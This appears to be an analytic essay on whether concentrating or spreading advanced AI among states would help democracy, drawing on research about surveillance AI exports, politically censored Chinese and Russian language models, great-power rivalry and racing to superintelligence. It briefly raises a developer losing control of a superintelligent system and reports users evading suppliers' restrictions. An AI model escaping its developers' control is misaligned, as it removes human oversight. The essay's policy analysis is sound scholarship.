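Latin America shows how much depends on a leader's choices. Schenoni and Mainwaring's *US hegemony and regime change in Latin America* examines 27 democratic breakdowns and 37 transitions to democracy between 1945 and 2010. The United States supported five coups, including those in Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1973. Even counting every sign of sympathy, the United States favoured at most 12 of the 27 breakdowns, and it opposed many of the others.

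American policy changed in 1977, when Jimmy Carter became president. Aid to Latin America fell from $210 million in 1978 to $54 million in 1979, and only autocracies lost money. When the Dominican army stopped the vote count in May 1978 to save the incumbent, Joaquín Balaguer, Carter publicly threatened to cut off aid, and the head of US forces in the region told the Dominican army chief by phone that the American military would oppose a coup. Balaguer accepted defeat. In 1977 only three of Latin America's twenty countries were democracies, and by 1990 the only clear autocracies were Cuba and Haiti.

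No hegemonic shock preceded this wave. The United States had recently lost the Vietnam War, and its power was not surging. Schenoni and Mainwaring judge that American embassies were relatively important in 22 of the 37 transitions, but acknowledge that some embassies may have backed the side that was already winning. That explanation fits the Dominican case less well, because the army had already stopped the vote count. American influence was weakest in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, the largest economies, which suggests that size gives a country some protection from outside pressure of either kind.

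### Ties, pressure and economic crises

Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way distinguish two sources of Western influence in their 2010 book *Competitive Authoritarianism*. Leverage is how vulnerable a government is to outside pressure, such as the loss of aid. Linkage is how closely a country is tied to the West through trade, migration, education, the media and civil society. Levitsky and Way followed 35 governments that held unfair multiparty elections in the early 1990s and found that most of those with strong linkage had become democracies by 2008. Where linkage was weak, pressure often produced an election or a new president, but not lasting democracy.

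The EU had both leverage over Slovakia and linkage with it. In 1997 the EU left Slovakia out of the first round of membership talks because of Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar's treatment of his opponents. Many Slovaks had a personal stake in joining, and a broad coalition removed him the next year. Supplying AI would also give a supplier a good deal of leverage, since the supplier could switch off models that a country's banks and hospitals rely on. It would probably create much less linkage, because a government can buy access to a model without sending students abroad or opening its media.

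*A Two-Step Theory and Test of Democratic Waves* (Houle, Kayser and Xiang, 2014; published in revised form in 2016) disputes the idea that democracy simply spreads across borders. It separates the fall of an autocracy from the choice of what replaces it. Using data on 125 autocracies from 1875 to 2004, Houle and colleagues find that economic crises bring dictators down, partly because rulers run out of money for their supporters and security forces. Crises cluster because neighbouring economies resemble each other. Once an autocracy has fallen, democratic surroundings make it more likely that a democracy will follow rather than another dictatorship. To check that political turmoil had not caused the crises, they use rainfall, which politics can't affect, to isolate changes in growth.

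This weakens Gunitsky's explanation of timing but doesn't refute it. He includes each country's growth in his models and finds that it has little effect, but the models predict democracy scores, which may hardly change when a crisis replaces one dictator with another. Great powers could also affect both steps, by rescuing a bankrupt client or by making democracy the obvious next choice. If AI causes severe economic disruption, the two-step theory implies that some autocracies will fall however AI is distributed. The number of healthy democracies nearby would then affect what replaces them, which is a reason to keep the middle-power democracies strong.

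### If the leading state becomes less democratic

The American dominance that Davidson forecasts would be a larger hegemonic shock than any in the twentieth century. Gunitsky's theory would predict a great democratic wave if American democracy were healthy at the time. This is an argument for concentration that Davidson omits from the list of pros and cons. If American democracy had broken down, the theory would predict a wave of countries imitating whatever had replaced it. Boix's results are just as discouraging for that case, because economic growth did not help democracy when autocratic powers were dominant.

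Neither theory has been tested on a leading state that changes its political system while it is rising. The nearest precedent is Germany, which became a dictatorship in 1933 and then grew quickly in power and prestige. The United States of 2026 is a weakened democracy, not a dictatorship, so a milder effect is more likely. The country may stop supporting democracy abroad, or support it only where the winning side is friendly to the United States.

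In July 2025 the State Department told its diplomats to avoid commenting on whether foreign elections were fair, nearly the opposite of their predecessors' instructions in 1978. The same month Donald Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, citing the prosecution of Jair Bolsonaro as one reason. Brazil's Supreme Court still convicted Bolsonaro two months later. Brazil could refuse because it has a large economy and sells much more to China than to the United States. A country that depended on American models to run its government might have found refusing harder, which is a reason for democracies to want AI that no single foreign government can withhold.

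A dominant United States might also lose interest in how other countries are governed. Gunitsky observes in the roundtable that rising powers intervene most when they face few constraints and serious threats, as the United States did after 1945 and after the attacks of September 2001. A country far ahead in AI would face few constraints but perhaps also few threats. Its system could still spread if other countries chose to copy it.

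### If several democracies share the lead

In Boix's theory, this world is most clearly good for democracy if all the AI powers are democracies. China makes that unlikely, and with China as one of the poles, the outcome would depend on who allies with whom. If democracies allied against autocracies, the order would resemble the Cold War. If the alliances were mixed, no great power would want to promote its own system, because doing so would offend its partners. The AI partnerships of 2026 look rather mixed, since the United States works with autocracies as well as democracies. In Boix's data, democracies had less protection under mixed alliances than under any other order except one dominated by autocratic powers.

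Gunitsky's estimates can't settle this question because they count only the American share of power as democratic. Taken literally, they would predict slightly less democracy if AI capability moved from the United States to Germany and Japan. The theory behind them doesn't imply this, since people could imitate Germany or Japan as easily as the United States. It does imply that a slow, even spread of AI would not set off a wave of regime change.

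EU enlargement is the best evidence that middle powers can promote democracy together. None of the EU's members was a superpower, yet candidate countries such as Slovakia accepted years of scrutiny to get in. But membership was an unusually large reward, and middle-power democracies don't always use their influence to promote democracy. During the 1990s, France protected friendly autocrats in several of its former African colonies while other Western governments were pressing for fair elections. If more countries supplied AI, a ruler cut off by one democracy could try another, unless the suppliers agreed on conditions for access.

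### If autocracies have sponsors of their own

Levitsky and Way use the term "black knight" for a government that shields an autocrat from Western pressure. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait played this role in Egypt, promising $12 billion in aid after the army overthrew the elected president in July 2013. American military aid was about $1.3 billion a year, so the generals could ignore Washington when it suspended part of that aid in the autumn. Two years earlier, Saudi and Emirati forces had entered Bahrain to support its monarchy during mass protests. In 2020 Russia lent Belarus $1.5 billion and offered police reinforcements while Alexander Lukashenko was suppressing protests over a rigged election.

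Such help doesn't always work. Adam Casey (2020), in *The Durability of Client Regimes*, studied dictatorships with foreign sponsors after 1945. American, British and French sponsorship did not make them last longer, but Soviet sponsorship did. Casey argues this is because the Soviet Union helped its clients build political controls over their armies, which made coups much harder, while Western sponsors mostly left the armies alone. Money and weapons may therefore matter less than expertise in controlling the people who could overthrow the ruler. AI could make that expertise easier to export, for instance through sales of surveillance technology.

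Sponsors also support friends more consistently than they support autocracy. Way argued in 2015 that Russia had done only modest damage to democracy among its neighbours, partly because it also helped opposition parties in countries whose governments were hostile to it. A sponsor may also be unable to help when an ally needs it. Russia saved Bashar al-Assad in Syria with its air force after 2015, but with its army tied down in Ukraine, it did not stop the rebels who overthrew him in December 2024.

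Autocrats learn from each other even without a sponsor. Houle and colleagues give the example of Togo, whose ruler watched dictators lose power in Benin and Zambia in the early 1990s and changed his own tactics. After the Arab Spring began, rulers elsewhere in the region turned to harsher repression.

More AI-capable autocracies would therefore probably make it harder for other autocracies to become democratic. The effect on existing democracies is less certain. In Boix's data, income protected democracies almost as well when the world was split into rival blocs, but allies of the United States were somewhat more likely to suffer a democratic breakdown during the Cold War than at other times. This risk is lower for rich democracies than for poor ones, where rival powers may each prefer a reliable strongman.

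### Whether allies could help keep the United States democratic

Other countries could also influence the US government. In his Forethought essay, Davidson suggests that middle-power democracies would want to, because they would expect a democratic United States to be a more dependable ally, but he gives no evidence that they could.

The strongest precedent is the American civil rights movement. *Cold War Civil Rights* (Dudziak, 2000) describes how foreign coverage of segregation embarrassed the US government while it was competing with the Soviet Union for support in Asia and Africa. In 1952, during the case that ended legal segregation in schools, the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that racial discrimination was harming American foreign policy. American activists and lawyers had created the pressure for change, but foreign opinion gave officials another reason to act because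 they feared losing those countries to a rival. By that logic, a multipolar world in which the United States had to compete for partners might help American democracy more than one in which it didn't need them.

The EU's experience with Hungary is a less hopeful precedent. The EU had treaties and courts, and it could withhold billions of euros from a small member state that depended on its money, but it could not stop democracy from declining there. Freezing EU funds may have contributed to Viktor Orbán's defeat in 2026 by hurting the economy, but it was voters who removed him. The United States is far less exposed to pressure from its allies than Hungary was.

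Allies that used their leverage over chips to defend the independence of American courts would also have less left for securing access to frontier models. Allies might have more influence in a short crisis. In the Dominican Republic, outside pressure worked because the election had already gone against the incumbent and the army only had to accept the result. If an American president refused to accept an election result, prompt recognition of the winner by every major ally could help officials and officers who were unsure whom to obey. There is no direct evidence that it would, and a president with loyal forces could ignore it.

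### Experiment and imitation

Davidson also thinks a variety of political and legal systems would help the world learn how to govern itself after advanced AI arrives. Democracies have learned from each other this way before. Two Australian colonies introduced the secret ballot with government-printed papers in 1856. Britain adopted it in 1872, and most American states had done so by 1892. Gunitsky ends *Aftershocks* by suggesting that democracy may outlast its rivals because it can absorb their best features without giving up its core.

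Some reforms spread between countries more easily than others. Houle and colleagues point out that governments can copy a pension reform on their own, whereas democratization requires both popular demand and a ruling group willing to give up power. Rules on how police may use AI could probably spread the way pension reforms do. Limits on a ruler's own power would spread less easily, because the ruler would have to accept them.

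It is also unclear how much this argument depends on a multipolar distribution of AI. Nearly 200 states could try different rules, and most of them will never build a frontier model. They need enough independence to choose their own rules and enough access to AI for the results to be informative. Davidson's fallback of a restrained American superintelligence would, if it worked, protect that independence even with one dominant state.

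The larger difficulty is that people often imitate powerful states rather than well-governed ones. Many admirers of Germany in the 1930s credited its political system with a recovery that owed a great deal to rearmament and heavy state spending. If a state grew rich from cheap energy and early access to chips, people could likewise give its political system too much credit. Several successful AI powers with different kinds of government would make that mistake less likely, but only if some of them were democracies.

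## What AI exports do to the buyer's politics

Selling AI to another country can affect its politics sooner than imitation or diplomatic pressure. A police force that buys facial recognition can find protesters it would once have missed, and a ministry that installs a language model from abroad also gets the political limits its developer trained into it. Both technologies are already being exported, so there is some evidence of how they affect the buyers.

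### How AI makes repression cheaper

Watching a whole population used to take an enormous staff. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million.

Facial recognition lets police find protesters days after a demonstration, when there is no crowd to protect them. The software turns each face in a crowd into a string of numbers and compares it with the photographs the state already holds for identity cards. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed activist, and police arrested him in the metro a week later. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 2023 and accepted that the police had used facial recognition. People who expect to be traced this way may stay at home, so a government can deter many people with few arrests.

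AI also makes censorship easier. Human censors can check only some posts, and keyword filters miss jokes and allusions, but a language model can read every message for its meaning. When people get their information from a chatbot, its developer can train it to refuse certain questions, so there is no post to delete. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders can find and count deleted posts, but only the user sees a refusal.

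Governments still need people to act on what the software finds. An officer has to go to the suspect's address, and a prosecutor has to bring the case. If a crowd is too large to arrest, soldiers have to be willing to shoot. Sheikh Hasina fled Bangladesh in August 2024 after the army decided not to fire on people breaking her curfew. Today's surveillance AI is therefore probably most useful against small protests and the early stages of large ones.

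Foreign suppliers can also provide some of the labour for surveillance. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. Zambia's president still lost the 2021 election.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that facial recognition suppresses protest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly three million government contracts. They found that about 28,000 of these were between facial-recognition companies and the police or other security agencies. They then compared prefectures, the administrative areas below China's provinces, from one quarter to the next.

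When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest. The estimate was 0.35 to 0.38 when based only on unrest that weather could explain. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers and putting a larger share of recruits in desk jobs. The technology seems to have replaced some patrols while creating work for people who could interpret its output.

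It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced later protest. Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look useless. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used weather conditions that make a local protest more likely on days when there is unrest elsewhere in China. They found that the same weather produced less unrest in places that already had more facial recognition. A stock of police AI one standard deviation larger cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. A larger joint stock of AI and cameras cut it by more than half, while cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run local government.

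The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range in the basic version that runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Unlike the weather, the stock of AI is not random, so a prefecture that bought a lot of facial recognition may also have recruited more informers. The result held when the researchers accounted for police hiring, but they could not measure every other kind of repression. They don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

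The contracts also helped the companies. After its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a company released about ten more software products over two years, a 49% increase, including some for commercial customers. It also became about three times as likely to start exporting, so repression at home in effect subsidized an export industry.

### Who buys surveillance AI, and from whom

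In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same four economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found 1,636 AI export deals between 2008 and 2021, in which 36 countries sold to 136. They compiled the list from a Carnegie Endowment bibliography, company websites and news reports, so it includes only public deals. China had the most deals, with 250, followed by the United States with 215.

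The table shows the average number of deals per buyer among the world's 100 largest economies. The second group combines autocracies with weak democracies, meaning countries that score below 7 on the Polity scale.

| Supplier | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| All other countries | 14.2 | 5.5 |
| Total | 18.2 | 8.5 |

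Mature democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance AI in total as weak democracies and autocracies, mainly because they are richer. To allow for this, Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with other advanced products, such as lasers, and adjusted for each buyer's GDP and distance from the seller. After these adjustments, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such difference, and neither did China's exports of other advanced products. Chinese aid didn't explain the pattern.

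The timing of the deals suggests that some governments bought Chinese surveillance AI to control unrest. When unrest in a weak democracy or autocracy rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a surveillance deal with China that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. Mature democracies did not respond this way, and unrest made no difference to purchases of American surveillance AI. Imports of Chinese weapons followed much the same pattern as imports of Chinese surveillance AI.

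Election quality declined in weak democracies and autocracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. The estimated decline was about as large for those that bought from the United States, but much less certain. Mature democracies that bought Chinese systems had no consistent decline. These results suggest that the buyer's own government matters more than the supplier's. They don't show that the purchases caused the decline, since a ruler who is tightening control may well buy surveillance AI and rig elections at the same time.

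In the study, one of the 21 countries that bought an above-median amount of Chinese AI during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 others. With so few cases, a gap at least that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five.

The trade data stop in 2021, before governments could buy today's language models. American companies may also have been less willing to announce sales to autocrats, although China's exports still stood out when the researchers excluded the United States. The two studies share their authors and some of their data, so they don't independently confirm each other.

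### What travels inside a language model

Since 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and companies to pass a security assessment before offering a model to the public. Regulators audit the results but leave most of the detail to the companies. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, usually 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. The five non-Chinese models refused less than 3% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply worse or more cautious in general. The Chinese model with the 10% refusal rate came out before the rules took effect.

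Some answers were worse than a refusal because they were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

Most of those models date from 2023, and the questions were all about China. How a Chinese model handles politics in other countries matters more to a foreign buyer. Liu and colleagues tested this on newer models by asking for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place names and the word for the government. When the requests were set in China, four Chinese models refused 86% of them and four American models refused 23%. When they were set in a foreign democracy, the Chinese models refused 24% and the American models refused none. Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with organizing a petition in a Canadian city but would not help with the same petition in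 China.

The Chinese models were especially likely to refuse requests that involved organizing people. They refused 54% of requests to organize support for a government, compared with 42% of requests that only criticized one. Older research found that Chinese censors similarly deleted calls to gather more consistently than they deleted complaints.

A Kenyan using a Chinese model to organize a petition in Nairobi would therefore usually get help, but might be refused about a quarter of the time. This harms democracy, though only modestly if other models are available. The experiment's only real foreign setting was a democracy, so the risk could be greater in a country whose ruler is close to Beijing.

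Counting refusals also misses answers that avoid the question or leave information out. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, 23% of answers avoided the request without refusing it, compared with 2% in English. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek blocked only 12 of 646 sensitive topics outright, and that it mostly suppressed information by leaving it out of its answers.

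A buyer who downloads the model avoids these limits if they come from a filter on the company's servers, but not if they are in the model's parameters. *R1dacted* (2025) studied censorship in DeepSeek models that ran locally. DeepSeek's V3 censored about 13% of 10,030 prompts chosen because its R1 model tended to censor them, so censorship varies a good deal even between models from the same company. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports earlier findings that R1's censorship persists across languages and passes to smaller models trained on its output.

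*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) traces the same kind of limit in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to post-training, the stage at which a developer teaches a raw model how to respond. The researchers trained the raw version to match the finished model's internal activity on harmless text. The match also held on other subjects, but failed on topics that are politically sensitive in China. When they repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama 2, the match held on those topics too.

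People who adapt an open-weight model can remove much of this. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), some groups have retrained R1 on factual answers to the questions it used to avoid, and others have edited out the parameters most associated with censorship. Both approaches largely preserved the model's other abilities. But later changes to the model can undo the fix. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer freely, but *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that this version went back to refusing once it was compressed to run on cheaper hardware. A government with good engineers can manage this problem by retesting the model after each change, but one that buys a finished chatbot from a contractor may not know that the model needs fixing.

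Buying from a democracy doesn't avoid the problem completely. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that state-controlled media around the world affect models through their training data, including models built in other countries. Commercial models give more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. Messing, one of the researchers, later found that newer models had memorized more state-media phrases than the models in the paper. Fortune (2026) notes that these findings don't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models. The influence of state media probably matters most for languages in which a government controls much of the available text.

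Russia, like China, produces restricted models. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT very often refused to answer questions in Russian about political figures. A multipolar AI landscape would probably include more developers that answer to autocratic governments, each with its own forbidden subjects.

### Help for democratic government and opposition movements

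AI can also help people govern themselves. In the best experiment so far, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a language model as a mediator in 2024. Small groups of British participants wrote down their views on divisive questions. The model drafted a statement for each group to agree on, then revised it after the members criticized it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. The result is promising, but no government had to act on what the groups agreed.

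The most rigorous evidence on how technology affects opposition movements concerns social media, which is older than today's AI. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied VK, a Russian social network, during the 2011 protests against electoral fraud. A 10% increase in a city's VK users raised the probability of a protest there by 4.6%. Within three years, owners on good terms with the Kremlin had taken control of the network from its founder. A technology can help protesters at first and become much less useful to them once the state adapts.

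Most of the evidence on AI itself comes from individual cases. While Imran Khan was in prison in Pakistan, his party used an AI copy of his voice to give campaign speeches. Candidates linked to the party won more seats than any other group in the February 2024 election, but Khan stayed in prison and his opponents formed the government. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) describes activists who built facial recognition to identify police officers who hid their identities at protests. In Portland, in the United States, a ban on the technology in public places did not stop one of these activists, because his use was private. Identifying an officer is most useful where a court or newspaper will act on it, so this tool is probably less useful in highly repressive countries.

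The evidence that AI helps rulers suppress protest is stronger than the evidence that it helps people organize. The Chinese study measured an effect on unrest across hundreds of prefectures, and nothing comparable exists for opposition movements. Surveillance systems will also probably help governments more than their opponents, because governments control the street cameras and the identity photographs. Language models give governments less of an advantage, since dissidents can use them too. AI mediation could help democracies that choose to adopt it.

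### What more suppliers would change

When suppliers compete, buyers can reject those whose terms they dislike, whether the buyer is a democracy avoiding political conditions or an autocrat avoiding a ban on repression. The surveillance trade is a fair test of which kind of buyer this helps more, because it has been multipolar for years. China and the United States together made only 28% of the deals, and the average weak democracy or autocracy bought nearly two-thirds of its systems from other countries.

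Suppliers' conditions seem to have had little effect in that market. Of the 23 American companies in the data, three restricted such sales: IBM based on the buyer's regime, Microsoft to police departments, and Google to all governments. Beraja and colleagues found that American exports leaned towards mature democracies before the first of these bans, in 2018, but not over the whole period to 2021. The bans may have stopped particular sales, but they did not visibly keep American surveillance AI away from undemocratic buyers, who could also buy from dozens of other countries.

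Users of newer AI can also get around a supplier's conditions. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned users, probably in China, who were using ChatGPT to debug and promote a tool for monitoring protests in the West. The tool appeared to run on a version of Llama, an open-weight model that Meta can't switch off. Buyers in democracies do this too. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. According to the newspaper, the unit planned to move the data to Amazon. Microsoft and Amazon are both American, so a buyer may be able to escape a supplier's conditions even when one country dominates the market.

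There is less evidence that competition protects democracies. They have a choice of suppliers, since mature democracies bought more than three-quarters of their surveillance AI from countries other than China and the United States. But the trade data don't show whether any of them used that choice to avoid a political condition. The clearest benefit so far is with language models, where a democracy can remove the censorship from a Chinese open-weight model or choose another model.

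On this evidence, having many suppliers has helped autocrats avoid conditions set by democracies more than it has helped democracies avoid conditions set by autocrats. In surveillance AI, though, most of that harm has already happened, and adding another exporter to the existing 36 countries would change little. More suppliers could make a bigger difference at the frontier, where a few American companies still lead and can refuse customers. A new frontier developer in Europe or Japan would give other democracies an alternative, but it would also give autocrats one if it sold to any willing buyer.

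An agreement among democratic suppliers to limit sales of surveillance AI would have to include Germany as well as the United States, since Germany was the second-largest exporter of "smart city" systems, after China. It would still leave out China, which made about a quarter of the sales to weak democracies and autocracies.

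## Rivalry and war between AI powers

The first drawback Davidson lists is that more AI powers would make war more likely. War, or even the fear of it, can weaken democracy at home. More AI powers form more pairs of rivals, which may lead to more crises. In a crisis, a government keeps more secrets and claims emergency powers, so legislatures, courts and journalists are less able to restrain it. If each of these steps holds, a multipolar landscape could make democracies less durable even if they never lose a war.

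N states form N × (N − 1) / 2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows faster than the number of states. Two AI powers form one pair, five form ten and ten form 45. But most pairs of states have no dispute serious enough to fight over. Mousseau and Shi (1999), in *A Test for Reverse Causality in the Democratic Peace Relationship*, note that the 181 independent states of 1992 formed 16,290 pairs, while a standard list includes only 71 wars between states from 1816 to 1992.

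### Whether more great powers mean more war

*Back to the Future* (Mearsheimer 1990) makes the best-known case that many great powers are more dangerous than two. With several powers, more pairs can fight, two states can ally against a third, and leaders find it harder to predict who will side with whom. In 1914 a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia drew five great powers into war in about a week. Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued the opposite in 1964. They thought a government with many rivals could give each only part of its attention, and that an opponent on one issue would often be a partner on another.

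History doesn't settle whether the number of great powers affects the risk of war. The Cold War is the only modern period with two great powers, and nuclear weapons may explain its peace just as well as the number of powers does. Athens and Sparta, and later Rome and Carthage, were also pairs of dominant powers, and both pairs fought ruinous wars. In periods with several great powers, the frequency of war has varied widely. *The Past and Future of War* reports that great powers were at war for 95% of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, 71% of the eighteenth and 29% of the years from 1815 to 1914. Europe had several great powers throughout, so their number can't explain the decline. *Empirical Support for Systemic and Dyadic Explanations of International Conflict*, a 1988 study by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman of European crises between 1816 and 1965, found that the number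 of poles made no detectable difference to the risk of war.

A single dominant power would rule out great-power war, since it would have no equal to fight. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that it would also discourage smaller wars, because nobody would want to provoke the leader. Monteiro disagreed in *Unrest Assured*, counting the United States at war in 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Those 22 years were less than a tenth of the country's history but contained more than a quarter of its time at war. Monteiro does not claim that one dominant power is worse than two or several, and he thinks the period is too short for a proper test. His theory also stops applying once the leader can control every other state's foreign policy. A country producing 99% of world output, as in Davidson's forecast, might be that strong, and wars would then be rare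 because resistance would be hopeless.

Scholars disagree about how many great powers there are. According to India's World, Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, dates a new multipolar period from 2017. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* likewise counts three poles today: China, Russia and the United States. In an exchange with Mearsheimer, one critic denied that the system is multipolar. Goddard, MacDonald and Nexon, in the same exchange, called a great-power war improbable and complained that Mearsheimer neglects the economic and diplomatic tools that could prevent one. Russia's place among the poles depends heavily on its nuclear weapons, since it is far behind in AI. Japan and Germany could end up with advanced AI but no nuclear weapons.

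The historical record gives no good reason to expect five AI powers to fight more often than two. The case for preferring a single AI power is stronger, if the only goal is to avoid great-power war.

### What a foreign threat does to democracy

There is more direct evidence that foreign threats weaken domestic checks on leaders. *Outside-In* (Gibler 2010) describes a two-stage process. When another state threatens the homeland, opposition parties have strong reasons to support the leader, who then uses their support to remove institutions that could block later decisions. Those institutions may not return when the threat passes.

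Karreth, Tir and Gibler, in *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals*, studied every democracy with a land neighbour from 1946 to 2016. They estimated how much each country's neighbours threatened its territory, even in peacetime, and found that democracies under high threat failed more often. They think this is partly because threatened states maintain large armies, which increase a leader's power at home.

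Leaders can also exaggerate a threat. When Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in 2024, he claimed he was protecting the country from North Korean communist forces. Prosecutors later accused him of having sent drones over Pyongyang to provoke a clash that would justify the decree. The opposition did not rally behind him, so Gibler's first stage did not occur. Weeks (2014), in *External Threats and Domestic Public Opinion*, expects threats to change people's views about freedom and order more in non-democracies, where leaders can more easily exaggerate the danger. A formal model by Di Lonardo, Sun and Tyson also suggests that foreign threats help autocrats keep power. Rivalry could therefore slow the spread of democracy as well as weaken existing democracies.

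There is substantial evidence to the contrary. Mousseau and Shi found that in the years before wars between 1816 and 1992, states moved towards democracy about as often as towards autocracy. This was also true of states that were already democratic. But the study measured broad changes in institutions, so it would largely miss events such as the American internment of people of Japanese descent during the Second World War, or Britain's postponement of elections.

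*Does War Influence Democratization?* (Mansfield and Snyder, 2012) found no sign in two centuries of data that war makes transitions to democracy less likely, and a few signs that it makes them more likely. One reason may be that governments in need of soldiers and taxes have sometimes granted the vote in return. Defeat can also discredit a dictatorship, as it did in Argentina after the Falklands War. However, these results concern how autocracies become democracies, and war might still damage a healthy democracy.

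*Settled Borders and Regime Type* (Gibler and Tir, 2010) acknowledges that earlier research generally failed to show that peace leads to democracy. Gibler and Tir suspect that this research confused the absence of fighting with a settled peace, in which neighbours no longer expect to fight. That distinction would reconcile much of the evidence, because survivors may demand reform after a war ends, while a long rivalry keeps giving leaders reasons to hold on to their extra powers.

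It is unclear whether any of this applies to AI. Gibler's theory is about neighbours who might seize land, and he argues that territorial disputes differ fundamentally from other conflicts. A German government that feared Chinese AI would not need a larger army on its border. But if people believed that a rival could soon disable their country's defences, they might react much as they would to a threat of invasion.

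### What AI adds to a crisis

Legislatures already struggle to keep up with military decisions. Under American law, a president must notify Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and usually must withdraw them within about 60 days unless Congress approves. An exchange of attacks between AI systems could be over before the 48-hour deadline. In that case, Congress could set rules in advance and investigate afterwards, but it could not decide whether to fight.

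Nuclear weapons raised the same problem. A US president can order a nuclear launch within minutes without anyone else's approval, and American democracy has survived this arrangement for decades. But no president has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, whereas governments regularly use cyberattacks. If AI makes such attacks more destructive, leaders could routinely use a power that legislatures have tolerated as a last resort.

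Speed also pressures governments to let machines make military decisions. If one side's AI responds to an attack in seconds, a rival that waits for an official's approval may lose the exchange. Even if both governments prefer to keep people in charge, they might still automate because neither can see what the other has done. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement covers nothing else and has no inspections. Automation would also make it harder for voters and courts to hold anyone responsible for an attack that no official specifically ordered.

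Fear of coming second may do even more to weaken oversight. If AI systems can take over AI research, a lead of a few months might become decisive. A government that believes this has reasons to hide its progress, avoid public debate and perhaps attack early. Even without a war, the detailed American framework for releasing frontier models is already secret.

### When the winner endangers its own democracy

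Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual case for racing to superintelligence defeats itself. They start from the assumptions behind that case, which are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive.

A state that expected to lose a race for a decisive advantage in AI would have good reason to attack its rival's data centres and chip factories first, especially if it thought the fighting could stay limited. The United States could hardly count on China failing to understand the stakes, because China would not be racing if it didn't understand them. The United States would also struggle to hide a project that needed enormous data centres. China might hold off attacking if it still hoped to win, but a race that close would leave neither side time for safety.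 Even if the project escaped attack, its developers could lose control of the system. That risk would be greatest if AI improved suddenly, which a decisive advantage requires.

Even if the United States avoided both dangers, it might not stay democratic. The company, project leader or officials in control of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies. They would also have built it quickly and in secret, with no public say in its design. Katzke and Futerman doubt that courts and elections could limit that much power.

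The atomic bomb is a partial precedent for superintelligence. Most members of Congress funded the Manhattan Project without knowing its purpose, and Harry Truman learned the details only after becoming president. The United States had the only atomic bombs until 1949 and remained a democracy. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made Truman return steel mills he had seized. The precedent is only partial because an atomic bomb is of little use for governing a country, while superintelligence could run its police and administration.

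Supporters of racing reply that losing to an autocracy would be worse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, puts his hopes in the American constitution. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain military superiority. A democratic winner would at least start with elections and independent courts, so its people would have some chance of keeping their freedom. Katzke and Futerman agree that a dominant United States would be better than a dominant China or Russia if it stayed democratic. But they compare racing with an agreement that nobody builds superintelligence, rather than with losing the race, so much depends on whether such an agreement could hold.

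Katzke and Futerman think it could, because they see the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does but would rather race than hold back alone. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their table gives the 2 to the state that holds back. That would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did, so it is presumably a slip.)

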